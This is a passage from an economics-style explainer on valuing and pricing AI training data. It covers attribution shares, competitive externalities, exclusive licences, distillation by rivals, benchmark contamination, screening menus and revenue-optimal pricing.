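A data source's share of a model's value depends on how performance is measured. When Wang and colleagues measured loss on mathematical text, papers from the research archive arXiv received far more credit than their share of the corpus. A test of recipes would presumably favour other sources. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) observe in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that a benchmark score captures only one part of an ability.

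Additivity helps, because credits from separate tests can be weighted and added together. If a company attributes 70% of a model's value to coding and 30% to writing, a source with 20% of the coding credit and 2% of the writing credit gets 14.6%. But someone has to choose those weights, and programmers and novelists would probably disagree about them. Publishing the tests in advance could also let sellers tailor their data to them, a form of manipulation that Burnat and Davidson consider. Wang and colleagues suggest saving copies of the model during training, which would let a developer estimate credits later with tests it had kept secret.

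A dataset's share also depends on the other data in the corpus. If a third owner submits a dataset identical to *A* and *B*, each share falls from 5 to 3.33 even though *A* and *B* haven't changed. This is defensible for dividing past revenue, because *A* was easier to replace. But it makes shares a poor guide to future purchases. Matlin and colleagues point out that data that helped a model learn a skill may add little once the model has learned it, while data that has contributed little so far may become useful after the model learns something else.

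Adding up scores for individual documents can also give a wrong estimate of their combined effect. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used influence functions to find the documents behind a model's toxic output. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Scoring individual tokens worked much better, because many high-scoring documents were mostly harmless. If a similar problem affects useful skills, a publisher's total could depend on whether the developer scores documents or tokens.

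Randomness in training affects shares as well as ablations. Ilyas and Engstrom separate the error in any prediction into a part that a better method could remove and a part due to this randomness, which no method can attribute to the data. They remove the randomness by fixing the starting weights and the order of the examples, then ask how that particular model would have changed with different training data. Wang and colleagues also value contributions to one particular run.

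This gives a clear answer for an existing model, but an owner's payment may depend on luck. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, general web pages had positive values for mathematics at the start of training, but these later fell to around zero, so a source could earn more if it happened to appear early. Averaging over several runs would be fairer to owners but would take several times as much computation.

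### A share is not a price

All these methods divide a total that must come from elsewhere. If *v* is a test score, each source gets a share of that score, which becomes money only when someone decides how much to distribute. *A Survey on Data Markets* treats allocating revenue to sellers as a separate function from setting prices for buyers. In Agarwal and colleagues' marketplace, one algorithm sets the price, another determines what the buyer pays, and the Shapley calculation only divides the proceeds.

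Treating a share as a price leads to odd results. With a single seller, the Shapley value is the buyer's entire gain. If rivals' access didn't matter, that is the most the buyer would pay, and paying it would leave the buyer no better off. With two sellers of identical data, each share is half the gain, but the buyer needs only one of the datasets and can make the sellers compete until the price falls close to the least they would accept.

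Counting the buyer as a participant greatly changes the shares. Suppose the value of 10 arises only when the buyer has at least one of the two identical datasets. The buyer adds nothing if it joins first and 10 in the other two thirds of orders, so its Shapley value is 6.67. Each seller gets 1.67 instead of 5. The axioms don't determine who should count as a participant, or whether the starting point should be an empty corpus or the buyer's current holdings.

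A Shapley share also doesn't reflect whether the buyer's rivals have the data. In the earlier example of a buyer with one competitor, the most the buyer would pay for the dataset ranged from $10 million to $18 million depending on who else would have it, even though it would have improved the buyer's model by the same amount each time. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their marketplace leaves this out, and mention that a hedge fund might pay extra for sole access to a dataset that predicts prices well.

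## How does a dataset's worth change when rivals have it too?

When one company buys a dataset, its competitors may lose customers even though they had no part in the sale. This is an externality between buyers, meaning a gain or loss to one buyer when another obtains the data. Other inputs have externalities too, but *A Survey on Data Markets* argues that they are especially prominent with data because data costs almost nothing to copy.

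A buyer usually makes less profit when a rival has the same dataset. The effect on the buyer's willingness to pay is harder to predict, because the rival's copy can lower both the buyer's profit with the data and its profit without the data.

### An exclusive sale with two firms

Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues (2022), in *Selling Information in Competitive Environments*, study a seller whose customers compete with one another. Their main example is an online platform that knows consumers' tastes and sells merchants help in showing each person the right product. Each firm chooses between two actions, only one of which is right. Its payoff is:

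payoff = *v* × [(1 if the firm is right, otherwise 0) − α × (share of its rivals that are right)]

Here *v* is what a right choice is worth to the firm, and α measures how strongly firms compete. If α is 0, rivals' choices don't affect the firm. If α is above 1, a firm loses more when all its rivals are right than it gains from being right itself, so identical firms would all be better off if none of them had the information.

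In a simple case, two firms have the same known *v*. Each firm guesses right half the time without the data and every time with it.

| Who has the data | Firm is right | Rival is right | Firm's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 | *v*(1/2 − α/2) |
| Only this firm | 1 | 1/2 | *v*(1 − α/2) |
| Both | 1 | 1 | *v*(1 − α) |
| Only the rival | 1/2 | 1 | *v*(1/2 − α) |

Suppose the seller offers one firm an exclusive licence and will supply its rival instead if the firm refuses. The firm will pay up to the difference between what it earns as the only holder of the data and what it earns if only its rival has it, *v*(1 − α/2) − *v*(1/2 − α) = *v*(1 + α)/2.

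If the seller supplies both firms, each expects its rival to have the data whether or not it buys the data itself. Each will therefore pay up to *v*(1 − α) − *v*(1/2 − α), or *v*/2, so the seller earns *v* from the two sales. An exclusive sale earns *v*(1 + α)/2, which is more than *v* only if α exceeds 1.

Without the threat to supply the rival, both firms have to guess if one refuses the exclusive licence. That firm will therefore pay only *v*(1 − α/2) − *v*(1/2 − α/2) for the licence, which is again *v*/2. The extra *v*α/2 in the first case comes entirely from the threat.

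The seller could also charge both firms a fee to sell the data to neither. A firm that refused would face a rival that had the data, so each will pay up to *v*(1/2 − α/2) − *v*(1/2 − α), or *v*α/2, and the seller earns *v*α without supplying any data. The table gives the seller's revenue if *v* is $10 million.

| Seller's offer | α = 0.5 | α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both firms get the data | $10 million | $10 million |
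| Exclusive licence, with the threat | $7.5 million | $15 million |
| Exclusive licence, without the threat | $5 million | $5 million |
| Both firms pay, and neither gets the data | $5 million | $20 million |

So the exclusive licence is never the best of the four when the firms are identical, but it can be when they differ. If a right choice is worth $10 million to one firm and $4 million to the other, and α is 0.5, the exclusive licence earns $7.5 million from the first firm, selling to both earns $7 million, and withholding the data earns $3.5 million. In general, selling exclusively to the firm with the higher value beats selling to both if α times that value exceeds the other firm's value.

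The seller's threat to sell to the rival is believable because the rival would pay for the data. But the rival would still pay *v*/2 for a copy after the first firm has bought one, which makes the seller's promise of exclusivity hard to believe. The first firm therefore needs a contract that prevents the second sale.

### Why buyers can limit exclusivity by ignoring the seller

In the full model of Bonatti and colleagues, each firm's *v* is known only to that firm. The seller asks each firm how much a right choice is worth to it, and sets the payments so that firms do best by answering truthfully. The seller then sends each firm a recommendation, which may be deliberately wrong.

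An exclusive buyer would like its rival to always be wrong. In the two-firm case, that would raise the buyer's payoff to *v*, and it would pay up to *v*(1/2 + α). If *v* is $10 million and α is 2, that is $25 million, compared with $15 million when the rival is right half the time. But a firm that always received bad advice would ignore it or do the opposite, so each firm's recommendation must be right at least as often as its own best guess. Bonatti and colleagues call this condition obedience.

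The seller can still choose when a firm gets the right recommendation. A firm with a low *v* gets it when its rival's *v* is also low, and gets a wrong one when the rival values exclusivity enough to pay for it. The firm doesn't know its rival's *v*, so it can't tell which recommendations to trust. Overall, the recommendations are right just often enough to do as well as guessing, so the firm is still willing to follow them.

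The more the two firms already know, the more often this forces the seller to inform both. If each firm can guess right half the time, the seller has to give both the right answer whenever both have a *v* below the median, which happens in a quarter of all pairs. If each can guess right three quarters of the time, the cut-off rises to the 75th percentile, and both firms fall below it in 56% of pairs (0.75 × 0.75).

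Sellers of training data face a similar limit. A seller could offer some buyers a degraded version of a dataset, but a developer that finds it harmful can leave it out of training. The seller therefore can't make an excluded firm's model worse than the one the firm could train on the data it already has. The better that data is, the less an exclusive buyer gains from keeping the dataset from the firm.

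Private values also lead some firms to pay for recommendations that don't improve their own decisions, because paying makes it less likely that their rival gets the right answer. In Bonatti and colleagues' numerical examples, fiercer competition raises the seller's revenue and lowers the firms' combined payoff.

The model makes strong assumptions: the seller can commit to any rule, every firm has the same α, and the information answers a single yes-or-no question. But a training corpus affects thousands of tasks, some of which matter much more to competition than others.

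### Posted prices

In many data marketplaces, sellers post a fixed price at which anyone can buy, so a buyer can't pay to keep the data from its rivals. *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality* models each buyer's payoff as its gain from the data, minus the price, minus the harm from other buyers' purchases. A buyer can't control that harm, so it picks the datasets with the largest gain after the price. Rivals' purchases lower its payoff but don't change what it will pay, as in the two-firm case without the threat.

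When each firm buys the dataset that is best for itself, all of them can end up worse off. Suppose each of 11 firms has a favourite dataset that would bring it $10 million after the price but cost each of the other ten firms $1 million. Another dataset would bring it $9.9 million and harm nobody. Each firm buys its favourite and gains $10 million, but loses $10 million because of the others' purchases, so it ends up with nothing. If all of them had bought the other dataset, each would have kept $9.9 million.

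The proposed remedy is a transaction charge. The marketplace estimates how much each purchase harms other buyers, charges the buyer a fraction of that amount, and credits the harmed firms with the same fraction of their losses, so the charges and credits cancel out. In the example, a rate of 2% is enough. It adds $0.2 million to the cost of the favourite, which then brings $9.8 million, less than the alternative. At a rate of 100%, with accurate estimates, buyers' choices always maximise their combined result.

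Accurate estimates would be hard to get because firms have little reason to reveal how much they compete. The combined result also covers only the buyers. If a firm loses customers because a rival has trained a better model, those customers may be better off, and a charge that discourages the rival from buying the data would take that benefit away.

### When a rival's copy changes the price

In both models the harm from a rival is the same whether or not the buyer has the data, so it cancels out of willingness to pay. In general it need not cancel. The effect of the rival's copy is:

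change in *w* = [profit if both have it − profit if only the rival does] − [profit if only the buyer has it − profit if neither does]

The result is zero for the payoffs in Bonatti and colleagues' model. For the invented figures at the start, it is (104 − 92) − (110 − 100), so the rival's copy raises *w* by $2 million.

**Buyers will pay less for a dataset that more of their rivals have when getting ahead is worth more than keeping up.** *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) considers a market where all customers choose the most accurate firm and divide equally between firms that tie. Suppose three identical firms share a market with a total profit of $60 million, and a dataset would make any of them more accurate.

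| Rivals that already have the data | Profit without it | Profit with it | Willingness to pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $20 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| One | $0 | $30 million | $30 million |
| Two | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |

If all three firms buy, each makes the same $20 million as at the start, less whatever it paid. With only two firms, buying would add $30 million whether or not the rival already had the data. The first to buy would go from $30 million to $60 million, and the second from nothing to $30 million.

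*Buying and Selling Information Under Competition* also finds that a buyer gains more from information when its competitor is less informed, so the first buyer has an advantage.

**Another firm's access to a dataset doesn't change what a buyer will pay for it if the harm to the buyer is the same whatever data the buyer has.** This is true of firms in unrelated markets, whose access does the buyer no harm. For example, a hospital chain will pay the same for medical images whether or not a video-game studio has them.

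**Buyers will pay more for data that rivals also have when falling behind would lose them more than getting ahead would gain them.** Customers may not miss a feature that no product has, but may leave a product that lacks it once a competitor offers it. Information can also be worth more when rivals act on it too. If data shows that demand will be strong, two firms that compete by setting prices will each want to raise them, and each can do so more safely if the other does the same. But if the firms compete by deciding how much to produce, both will expand, the market price will fall, and each will profit less from the data than if it alone had it.

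Bimpikis, Crapis and Tahbaz-Salehi show in *Information Sale and Competition* that a seller's best strategy depends on how its buyers compete. When firms want to move in the same direction as their rivals, the seller does best by selling all of them its most accurate information. When they want to move in the opposite direction, it does best by supplying fewer firms or distorting the information. AI developers compete on price, capacity and quality at the same time, so neither case describes them exactly.

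### Selling to a competitor

The owner of a dataset may compete with the buyer. *Selling Data to a Competitor* (Gradwohl and Tennenholtz, 2023) models two shops at opposite ends of a street. Customers are spread evenly along the street, and each chooses the shop with the lower total of price and travel cost. Shop B knows where everyone lives and can offer each person a different price, while Shop A lacks this data and has to charge everyone the same.

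The table applies their formulas to a street where travelling the full length would cost all the customers a combined $64 million. Profits are in millions of dollars, before any payment for the data. Positions run from 0 at shop A to 1 at shop B.

| Data that B supplies to A | A's profit | B's profit | Total profit | Change for customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 | 36 | 44 | – |
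| All customers | 16 | 16 | 32 | +16 |
| Customers between 1/4 and 3/8 | 11 | 35 | 46 | +1 |
| Customers between 0 and 1/2 | 16 | More than 56 | More than 72 | Worse than −24 |

Supplying all the data makes the shops compete for each customer individually. A gains $8 million and B loses $20 million, so no price would satisfy both.

The customers between 1/4 and 3/8 live nearer to A but buy from B, because B can undercut A's single price. If A has data on only these customers, it can win them with personal offers. A then gains $3 million and B loses $1 million, so both come out ahead if B sells A the data for any price between those amounts. No customer is worse off, and some pay less.

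The last row is the best outcome for the shops. Once A has data on its whole half of the street, it no longer needs its posted price to attract anyone nearby, so it can set that price very high without losing profit. That price was the only alternative for people in B's half, so B can now charge them almost everything the product is worth to them. B would gain even if it gave the data away. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz note that A might instead keep its posted price lower, in which case the shops would make less.

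An outside seller has a similar reason to hold data back. In the model in *Selling strategic information in digital competitive markets* (Bounie, Dubus and Waelbroeck, 2021), a data broker withholds some consumer information to soften competition between the firms it supplies.

In these models, firms use data to set prices, but AI developers mostly use it to improve their products. Competitors can gain from sharing in that case too. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) defines a firm's profit as its share of customers multiplied by the chance that a visiting customer buys, which rises with the accuracy of the firm's model.

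Suppose a large firm sells to 60% of its visitors and a small one sells to 50%. The large firm gets all of the small firm's data, which raises its share of visitors who buy to 66%. In return, the small firm gets just enough data to raise its share to 55%. Both shares have risen by a tenth, so customers divide between the firms as before and each firm makes 10% more profit.

Colin-Mourre and colleagues simulated this arrangement with hotel bookings from the travel website Expedia. They trained models to predict which of 100 groups of hotels a customer would book, and divided 20,000 bookings among two to ten imaginary firms. Profits rose by between 8% and 68%, and rose most when the prediction was difficult and the firms were similar in size.

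These gains depend on better predictions increasing total sales. If customers would have booked a hotel anyway, one firm gains a booking only by taking it from another. In Tang and colleagues' model, where only market share counts, two firms that exchange data get half the market each if they shut out a third firm, but only a third each if they let it in. An AI company that expects better models to bring in new customers therefore has more reason to accept non-exclusive licences than one competing for existing customers.

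### How exclusivity erodes without a resale

An exclusive licence stops the seller from licensing the dataset to rivals, but a rival may still be able to catch up in other ways. One is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a strong model. By distilling the licensee's model, a rival can pick up some of the skills that model learned from the dataset without ever seeing the dataset itself.

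In September 2026 the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the six had taken billions of tokens from these models since at least late 2024, which shortened their development times and reduced their training costs. The skills that DeepSeek allegedly targeted include legal work and creative writing, for which a developer might otherwise pay for specialist data. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

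China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to train competitors.

Distillation can require little data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used those to further train one of Alibaba's models. Reuters adds that distillation can preserve selected skills but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. A US official told Reuters that distillation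 was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one of several factors. The investigation doesn't measure how much of one licensed dataset's benefit passes to a rival.

The two-firm model can show why that fraction matters. Suppose a firm without the data can recover a fraction *s* of its benefit by distilling the other firm's model, so that it is right (1 + *s*)/2 of the time instead of half. The exclusive licence, with the threat, is then worth:

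*v*(1 − α(1 + *s*)/2) − *v*((1 + *s*)/2 − α) = *v*(1 + α)(1 − *s*)/2

With *v* at $10 million, α at 2 and *s* at 40%, the price falls from $15 million to $9 million. Part of the fall comes from the rival being better informed. The rest comes from the buyer's option to refuse the licence and distil the rival's model instead. A buyer that wouldn't distil would pay up to $11 million. The revenue from selling to both firms also falls by 40% if either would distil the other's model, so distillation lowers the data's price but doesn't change when an exclusive sale earns more than selling to both.

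This calculation treats distillation as free and immediate, but it takes time and many queries. The US agencies also advise AI companies to detect suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. Distillation is probably a greater threat to the value of data used to teach a general skill, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, than to that of a large archive of facts, which a rival would have to extract question by question.

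A rival can also look for a substitute. In the two-firm model, a firm whose competitor has the data gains *v*/2 from an equivalent dataset. If *v* is $10 million, that gain is $5 million, so the rival will buy an equivalent dataset offered by another owner for $3 million, and the first buyer will lose its exclusivity. The first buyer could have bought the substitute too, so it wouldn't have paid much more than $3 million for the original. Removing one publisher's website left many copies of its articles elsewhere on the web, so an exclusive licence for news may keep less from rivals than it appears to.

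Leaked copies have the same effect as licensed ones, although a company that trains on a leaked copy takes a legal risk that a licensed buyer does not. *Information Sale and Competition* finds that leakage strengthens a seller's incentive to restrict supply. Dataset sellers have a further reason to do so, because a copy can leak from each additional customer.

A buyer should pay for exclusivity only for as long as it expects the advantage to last, which may be shorter than the contract. Suppose exclusivity is worth $8 million a year, and the buyer expects rivals to catch up after nine months. A three-year exclusive licence is then worth $6 million more than a non-exclusive one, not $24 million.

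### Test data

Unlike training data, test data can lose its value once a model has trained on it, even if no other company has ever seen it. A high score on a benchmark may then show only that the model has memorized the answers, which makes the benchmark a poor test of that model.

If a rival's model has trained on a test's questions and the buyer's has not, the buyer can still use the test to measure its own progress, but it can no longer compare the two models fairly. Owners of test data therefore have reason to keep the questions secret even from their customers, for example by running the test themselves and selling only the scores. More customers can then make the product more valuable, because a score is more informative when it can be compared with rivals' scores on the same test.

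## How can a seller set prices without knowing what the buyer already holds?

A seller that knew what data a buyer already had, how it planned to use the new data and who its rivals were could work out the most that buyer would pay, and charge slightly less. But usually only the buyer knows these things, and it has no reason to reveal them. For example, a developer with almost no legal text could get a lower price by claiming to have plenty.

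Sellers of software and airline seats have a similar problem and often respond with screening. They offer several versions at different prices, and each buyer's choice reveals something about what that buyer would pay. Airlines have a reason to keep cheap seats uncomfortable, because business travellers will pay more to avoid them. A data seller could offer a cheaper version with some of the records or labels removed. Offering both versions raises revenue only if the cheaper one is unattractive to the buyers who would pay most for the full one.

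### Selling part of the information

Much of the research on screening with information starts from *The Design and Price of Information* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2018). *Markets for Information* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2018) summarises it using a lender who is deciding whether to approve a loan and can buy a report on the borrower. The lender already has an opinion of the borrower, which the seller doesn't know.

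An invented example shows why a partial report can help the seller. Suppose a correct decision is worth $100 to a lender. A confident lender thinks the borrower has an 80% chance of repaying, so without a report it lends and expects to be wrong 20% of the time. A doubtful lender thinks the chance is 40%, so it refuses and expects to be wrong 40% of the time. The partial report flags half of the borrowers who would default and none who would repay.

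| Report | Worth to the confident lender | Worth to the doubtful lender | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | $20 | $40 | $40 |
| Partial | $10 | $10 | $10 |

Suppose the two kinds of lender are equally common. A seller who offers only the full report earns an average of $20 per lender, whether it charges $20 and sells to both or charges $40 and sells only to the doubtful one. If the seller offers both reports, the confident lender buys the partial one, the doubtful lender has no reason to switch from the full one, and the average rises to $25.

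This wouldn't work with an ordinary product that loses half its value to every buyer when the seller halves it. The half-size version would be worth $20 to the doubtful lender. Buying it for $10 would leave that lender $10 better off, so the seller could charge no more than $30 for the full version, and the average would again be $20. The partial report works because it loses half its value to the confident lender and three quarters to the doubtful one. *How to Sell Information Optimally* (2020) notes that buyers can even disagree about which of two partial products is better.

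Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin show that with two possible states and two possible actions, as here, the best menu has the full report and at most one partial version, however many kinds of lender there are. The seller should make the partial version by withholding some information, never by adding unbiased noise. Equifax, a credit bureau, sells three versions of a service that warns lenders about a borrower's new debts. The versions differ in how many kinds of warning sign they include.

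Often the partial version isn't worth offering. *Is Selling Complete Information (Approximately) Optimal?* (Bergemann, Cai and colleagues, 2022) finds that selling only the full report is best when lenders' beliefs are spread symmetrically around even odds, and that with two states and two actions it always earns at least half as much as the best menu. But with two states and many possible actions, the best menu can out-earn the full report alone by a factor proportional to the number of actions. With three states and three actions, that factor can be arbitrarily large, depending on the set of buyers.

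### Combining cheap versions

A menu can fail if buyers combine its cheaper items. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing*, give the example of a seller that charges $1,000 for a list of male customers, $1,000 for a list of female customers and $3,000 for the complete list. Nobody would pay $3,000, because the two smaller lists together cost $2,000.

Charging less for noisier data can fail in the same way. Suppose a seller offers a sales forecast with a random error of variance 1 for $500, and one with variance 2 for $200. A buyer can get two copies of the cheaper forecast, perhaps through two accounts, and average them. If the errors are independent, the average has variance 1 and costs $400 instead of $500.

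Wu and colleagues add that a bundle of cheap products can draw buyers away from an expensive one without reproducing it. If each copy of the partial credit report flags a different random half of likely defaulters, two copies together flag 75% of them. The pair is worth $25 to the doubtful lender and costs $20, which makes it a better deal than the full report at $40. The seller can prevent this by flagging the same half in every copy. The owner of an archive should likewise use one fixed sample as the cheap version for every customer.

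### Two safety classifiers and one price

Huang and colleagues found that buyers of training data can also defeat a menu by changing how they use their own data. Their example again uses the two companies whose safety classifiers are each right 70% of the time. A's classifier raises false alarms on 10% of all responses and makes misses on 20%, while the figures for B's are 8% and 22%. A dataset that removes 55% of false alarms and every miss would raise A's accuracy by 25.5 percentage points and B's by 26.4.

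Suppose 2.5% of buyers are like A, 37.5% are like B, and the other 60% are like C, a company with a less accurate classifier. If each company combined the new data with its own as the seller recommends, the menu below would be best. A price of 0.10 is the value of ten percentage points of accuracy.

| Dataset | False alarms removed | Misses removed | Price | Intended buyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
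| A's version | 20% | 40% | 0.10 | A |
| B's version | 55% | 100% | 0.26 | B |
| Full | 100% | 100% | 0.35 | C |

The average revenue is 0.31 per company. A has no reason to choose B's version, which would leave it with 0.695 after paying for it, compared with 0.700 from its own version.

But the buyer doesn't have to follow the recommendation. B's version identifies every harmful response and 55% of the safe ones. It doesn't classify the rest, and the seller recommends that the buyer use its own classifier for those. But since B's version catches everything harmful, the rest must be safe. A can therefore set its own classifier to allow everything, which Huang and colleagues call retuning. The retuned classifier is right only half the time by itself, but it makes no mistakes when combined with B's version. A ends up with 1 − 0.26 = 0.74.

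B and C can do the same. All three would buy B's version, and the seller would earn 0.26 per company instead of 0.31. Once the seller allows for retuning, its best option is to offer only the full dataset, at 0.30. All three companies buy it, since A and B each have errors on exactly 30% of responses and C has more. At 0.35, only C would buy, and average revenue would be 0.21.

The figure of 0.31 is therefore unattainable when buyers can use the data as they like. Even when B buys the version meant for it, B would do better by ignoring the seller's instructions.

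### Why a single price can be best

The general result covers many possible companies. Write α for a company's false alarms and β for its misses, both as shares of all cases. A dataset that removes a fraction *q*₁ of the false alarms and *q*₂ of the misses, at price *t*, brings the company:

net gain = α·*q*₁ + β·*q*₂ − *t*

This looks like a shop selling two products, and the best menu for two ordinary products can include partial bundles. Retuning changes the result, as Huang and colleagues show in three steps:

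1. Some companies have classifiers no better than guessing, so α + β = ½. One may flag everything and another nothing, but each can copy the other at no cost. Any menu must therefore leave them all with the same net gain, *r*.
2. A company with a better classifier can ignore it and copy them too. Its accuracy minus its payment must therefore be at least ½ + *r*. Its accuracy starts at 1 − α − β, so its net gain must be at least α + β − *p*, where *p* = ½ − *r*.
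3. Selling only the full dataset at price *p* gives each buyer exactly that minimum, and companies with fewer errors buy nothing. Under a regularity condition, a seller that leaves buyers with smaller gains earns more, so no menu with the same *r* can beat this one.

The best price is the *p* that maximises *p* times the share of companies whose α + β is at least *p*. The seller needs to know only how total error rates vary across companies, not what any particular company holds. For example, if every possible combination of α and β is equally common, the best price is about 0.29, and two thirds of companies buy.

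The regularity condition is:

3*f*(*x*) + *x*·∇*f*(*x*) ≥ 0

Here *x* is the pair (α, β), *f*(*x*) is how common companies with those error rates are, and ∇*f* describes how *f* changes as the error rates rise. The condition limits how quickly companies can become rarer as their errors increase. If both error rates double, *f* must not fall by more than a factor of eight. A uniform distribution easily meets the condition, but a market where nearly every company has a very accurate classifier and a few have poor ones might not. A single price could still be best in that market, but this proof wouldn't show it.

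Huang and colleagues extend the result to tasks with more than two categories, such as identifying dog breeds. The companies must be training classifiers for the same task and differ only in how noise has corrupted their labels.

### Which assumptions fit language models?

The theorem assumes a single seller that can produce any version of the data at no cost, including one that eliminates every error. Verified labels might come close to eliminating every error for a narrow classifier, but no dataset makes a language model right about everything. The single-seller assumption also fails when publishers have similar archives and can undercut one another.

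It also assumes that, given the correct answer, the new data's errors are independent of those in the buyer's data. This is doubtful for text, because two collections drawn from the web are likely to share misconceptions and to be weak on the same obscure subjects. The new data's value would then depend on how much it overlaps with the buyer's, so the seller would again need to know what the buyer holds.

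Every company in the model also gains the same amount from a correct answer and knows its own error rates, and none of them compete. A language model has thousands of uses with different error rates and profits, and its developer usually has rivals. The regularity condition is hard to check because nobody outside the companies has measured how their errors are distributed.

Retuning probably matters beyond the cases the theorem covers. After buying data, a developer can change its training mixture, repeat some sources more often or drop its own inferior text. A seller planning a degraded version should therefore consider how useful that version would be to a buyer that reorganised its training around it.

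The partial credit report example still holds, because a lender reviewing one application has already formed its opinion of that borrower and has no classifier left to retune. But if the same lender bought past loan records to train a scoring model for future applicants, it could choose which kinds of mistake the model made and look for the cheapest dataset that corrected them.

### Data made to order

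*An Instrumental Value for Data Production and its Application to Data Pricing* (Ai, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, models a seller that can make data to order. In this model, the seller charges each buyer the full amount the data is worth to that buyer, so buyers gain nothing from the trade.

Each buyer wants to predict the outcome for a particular kind of case, such as the audience for the television show it is producing. The seller doesn't know which case that is. It asks, and then produces *n* noisy measurements of exactly the case the buyer names. The data's value to the buyer depends on how much it reduces the variance of the prediction, meaning the buyer's uncertainty about it:

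value = ½ ln(variance before / variance after)

Suppose the variance starts at 1, each measurement has noise of variance 1, and the seller supplies three measurements. The variance falls to 1/4. This reduction is worth ½ ln 4, or about 0.69, which is what the seller charges. The table shows what the same measurements are worth to buyers who want to predict something else.

| Buyer's own question | Variance after | Value | Price |
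| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The one it named | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| A related one (squared correlation of 0.5) | 0.625 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| An unrelated one | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |

The seller charges what the data is worth to a buyer who wants answered the question it was made for. The data is worth less to anyone else, so a buyer can't gain by naming the wrong question. The seller can therefore learn what a buyer would pay from the question it asks.

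This assumes that the seller knows what buyers already know. In the pricing model, all buyers start with the same public beliefs, and only their questions are private. Suppose instead that one buyer already has three measurements of the case it asks about. Three more would reduce its variance from 1/4 to 1/7, which is worth only 0.28 to it, whereas a buyer who starts with nothing values three measurements at 0.69. Both make the same request, so the seller can't tell them apart. At a price of 0.69 the better-informed buyer refuses, and at 0.28 the other buyer pays 0.41 less than the measurements are worth to it.

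| | Huang and colleagues | Ai and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the seller doesn't know | How good the buyer's own data is | What the buyer wants to predict |
| Buyers' tasks | The same | Different |
| Best offer | One full dataset at one price | A different dataset for each request |
| What buyers keep | Often a gain | Nothing |

Ai and colleagues also assume that every buyer puts the same money value on a given reduction in uncertainty. That assumption too would fail if a hospital and a hobbyist asked the same question, because they would value the same reduction differently.

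Making data to order resembles commissioned labelling, in which a developer submits its own images and pays for labels. The owner of an existing archive has less freedom. If the owner gave every buyer the whole archive, each would claim to have whichever question had the lowest price. The owner can instead sell summaries that each suit one question. For example, a buyer whose question depends only on the average of two records learns as much from that average as from both records, and nothing from the difference between them.

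Ai and colleagues prove that an archive owner generally can't take the buyer's entire gain, but can come within ln κ of it, where κ measures how unevenly the archive covers different questions. The buyer again keeps nothing if coverage is perfectly even (κ = 1), and keeps at most 0.69 if κ is 2. These results are for linear regression, a simple statistical method. A language model is meant to answer all kinds of questions, so it is hard to imagine a summary tailored to just one.

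### Buyers with limited budgets

Even a seller who knows what every buyer would pay can set the wrong price by treating data like an ordinary good. *Revenue-Optimal Pricing for Budget-Constrained Buyers in Data Markets* (Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2026) studies a marketplace that posts one price for each dataset. Buyers have fixed budgets and can buy part of a dataset for part of the price.

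For ordinary goods in a market of this kind, the price that makes demand equal supply also brings in the most revenue. This does not hold for data. Suppose a marketplace has one dataset and 100 buyers. One buyer has a budget of $2 million, the other 99 have $1.9 million each, and each buyer values the dataset at its entire budget.

| Price | Who buys | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2 million (market-clearing) | One buyer | $2 million |
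| $1.9 million | All 100 | $190 million |

Many buyers can have the same records, so the usual definition of market clearing needs adapting. Under one adaptation, the market clears when the buyer that wants the most data wants exactly one dataset. At $1.9 million, the richest buyer could afford 1.05 datasets and would ask for that much if it ignored the limit on supply. The price therefore has to rise to $2 million, which prevents 99 sales that would have left the richest buyer no worse off.

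The conflict disappears if buyers take into account that only one whole dataset exists. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues prove that at least one revenue-maximising set of prices is then always an equilibrium.

Finding those prices is difficult when there are many datasets. The revenue from one buyer is:

revenue = the smaller of its budget and the total price of all datasets worth at least their price to it

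Raising one price may therefore earn the seller nothing more from a buyer that has already spent its budget. As with a single dataset, the seller only needs to consider prices that match some buyer's value, but with 20 buyers and ten datasets that still leaves about 10 trillion combinations of prices. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues prove that no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the maximum revenue in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

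A marketplace can always earn at least half the maximum revenue by taking the datasets one at a time, in any order, and giving each the price that adds the most revenue. A more complicated, randomised procedure earns at least 63% of the maximum on average. Both procedures require the marketplace to know every buyer's budget and values. They also assume that a group of datasets is worth the sum of their separate values to a buyer, with no substitutes or complements.

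### What an auction can reveal

A seller that doesn't know what buyers would pay can ask them to bid. Search engines sell advertising space this way, with a separate auction for each search term. Auctions suit that market because only a few advertisements fit on a page. But if a seller will supply a dataset to everyone, nobody has a reason to outbid anyone else, so the seller has to create scarcity, for example by auctioning an exclusive licence or by selling a licence to each of the three highest bidders at the fourth-highest bid.

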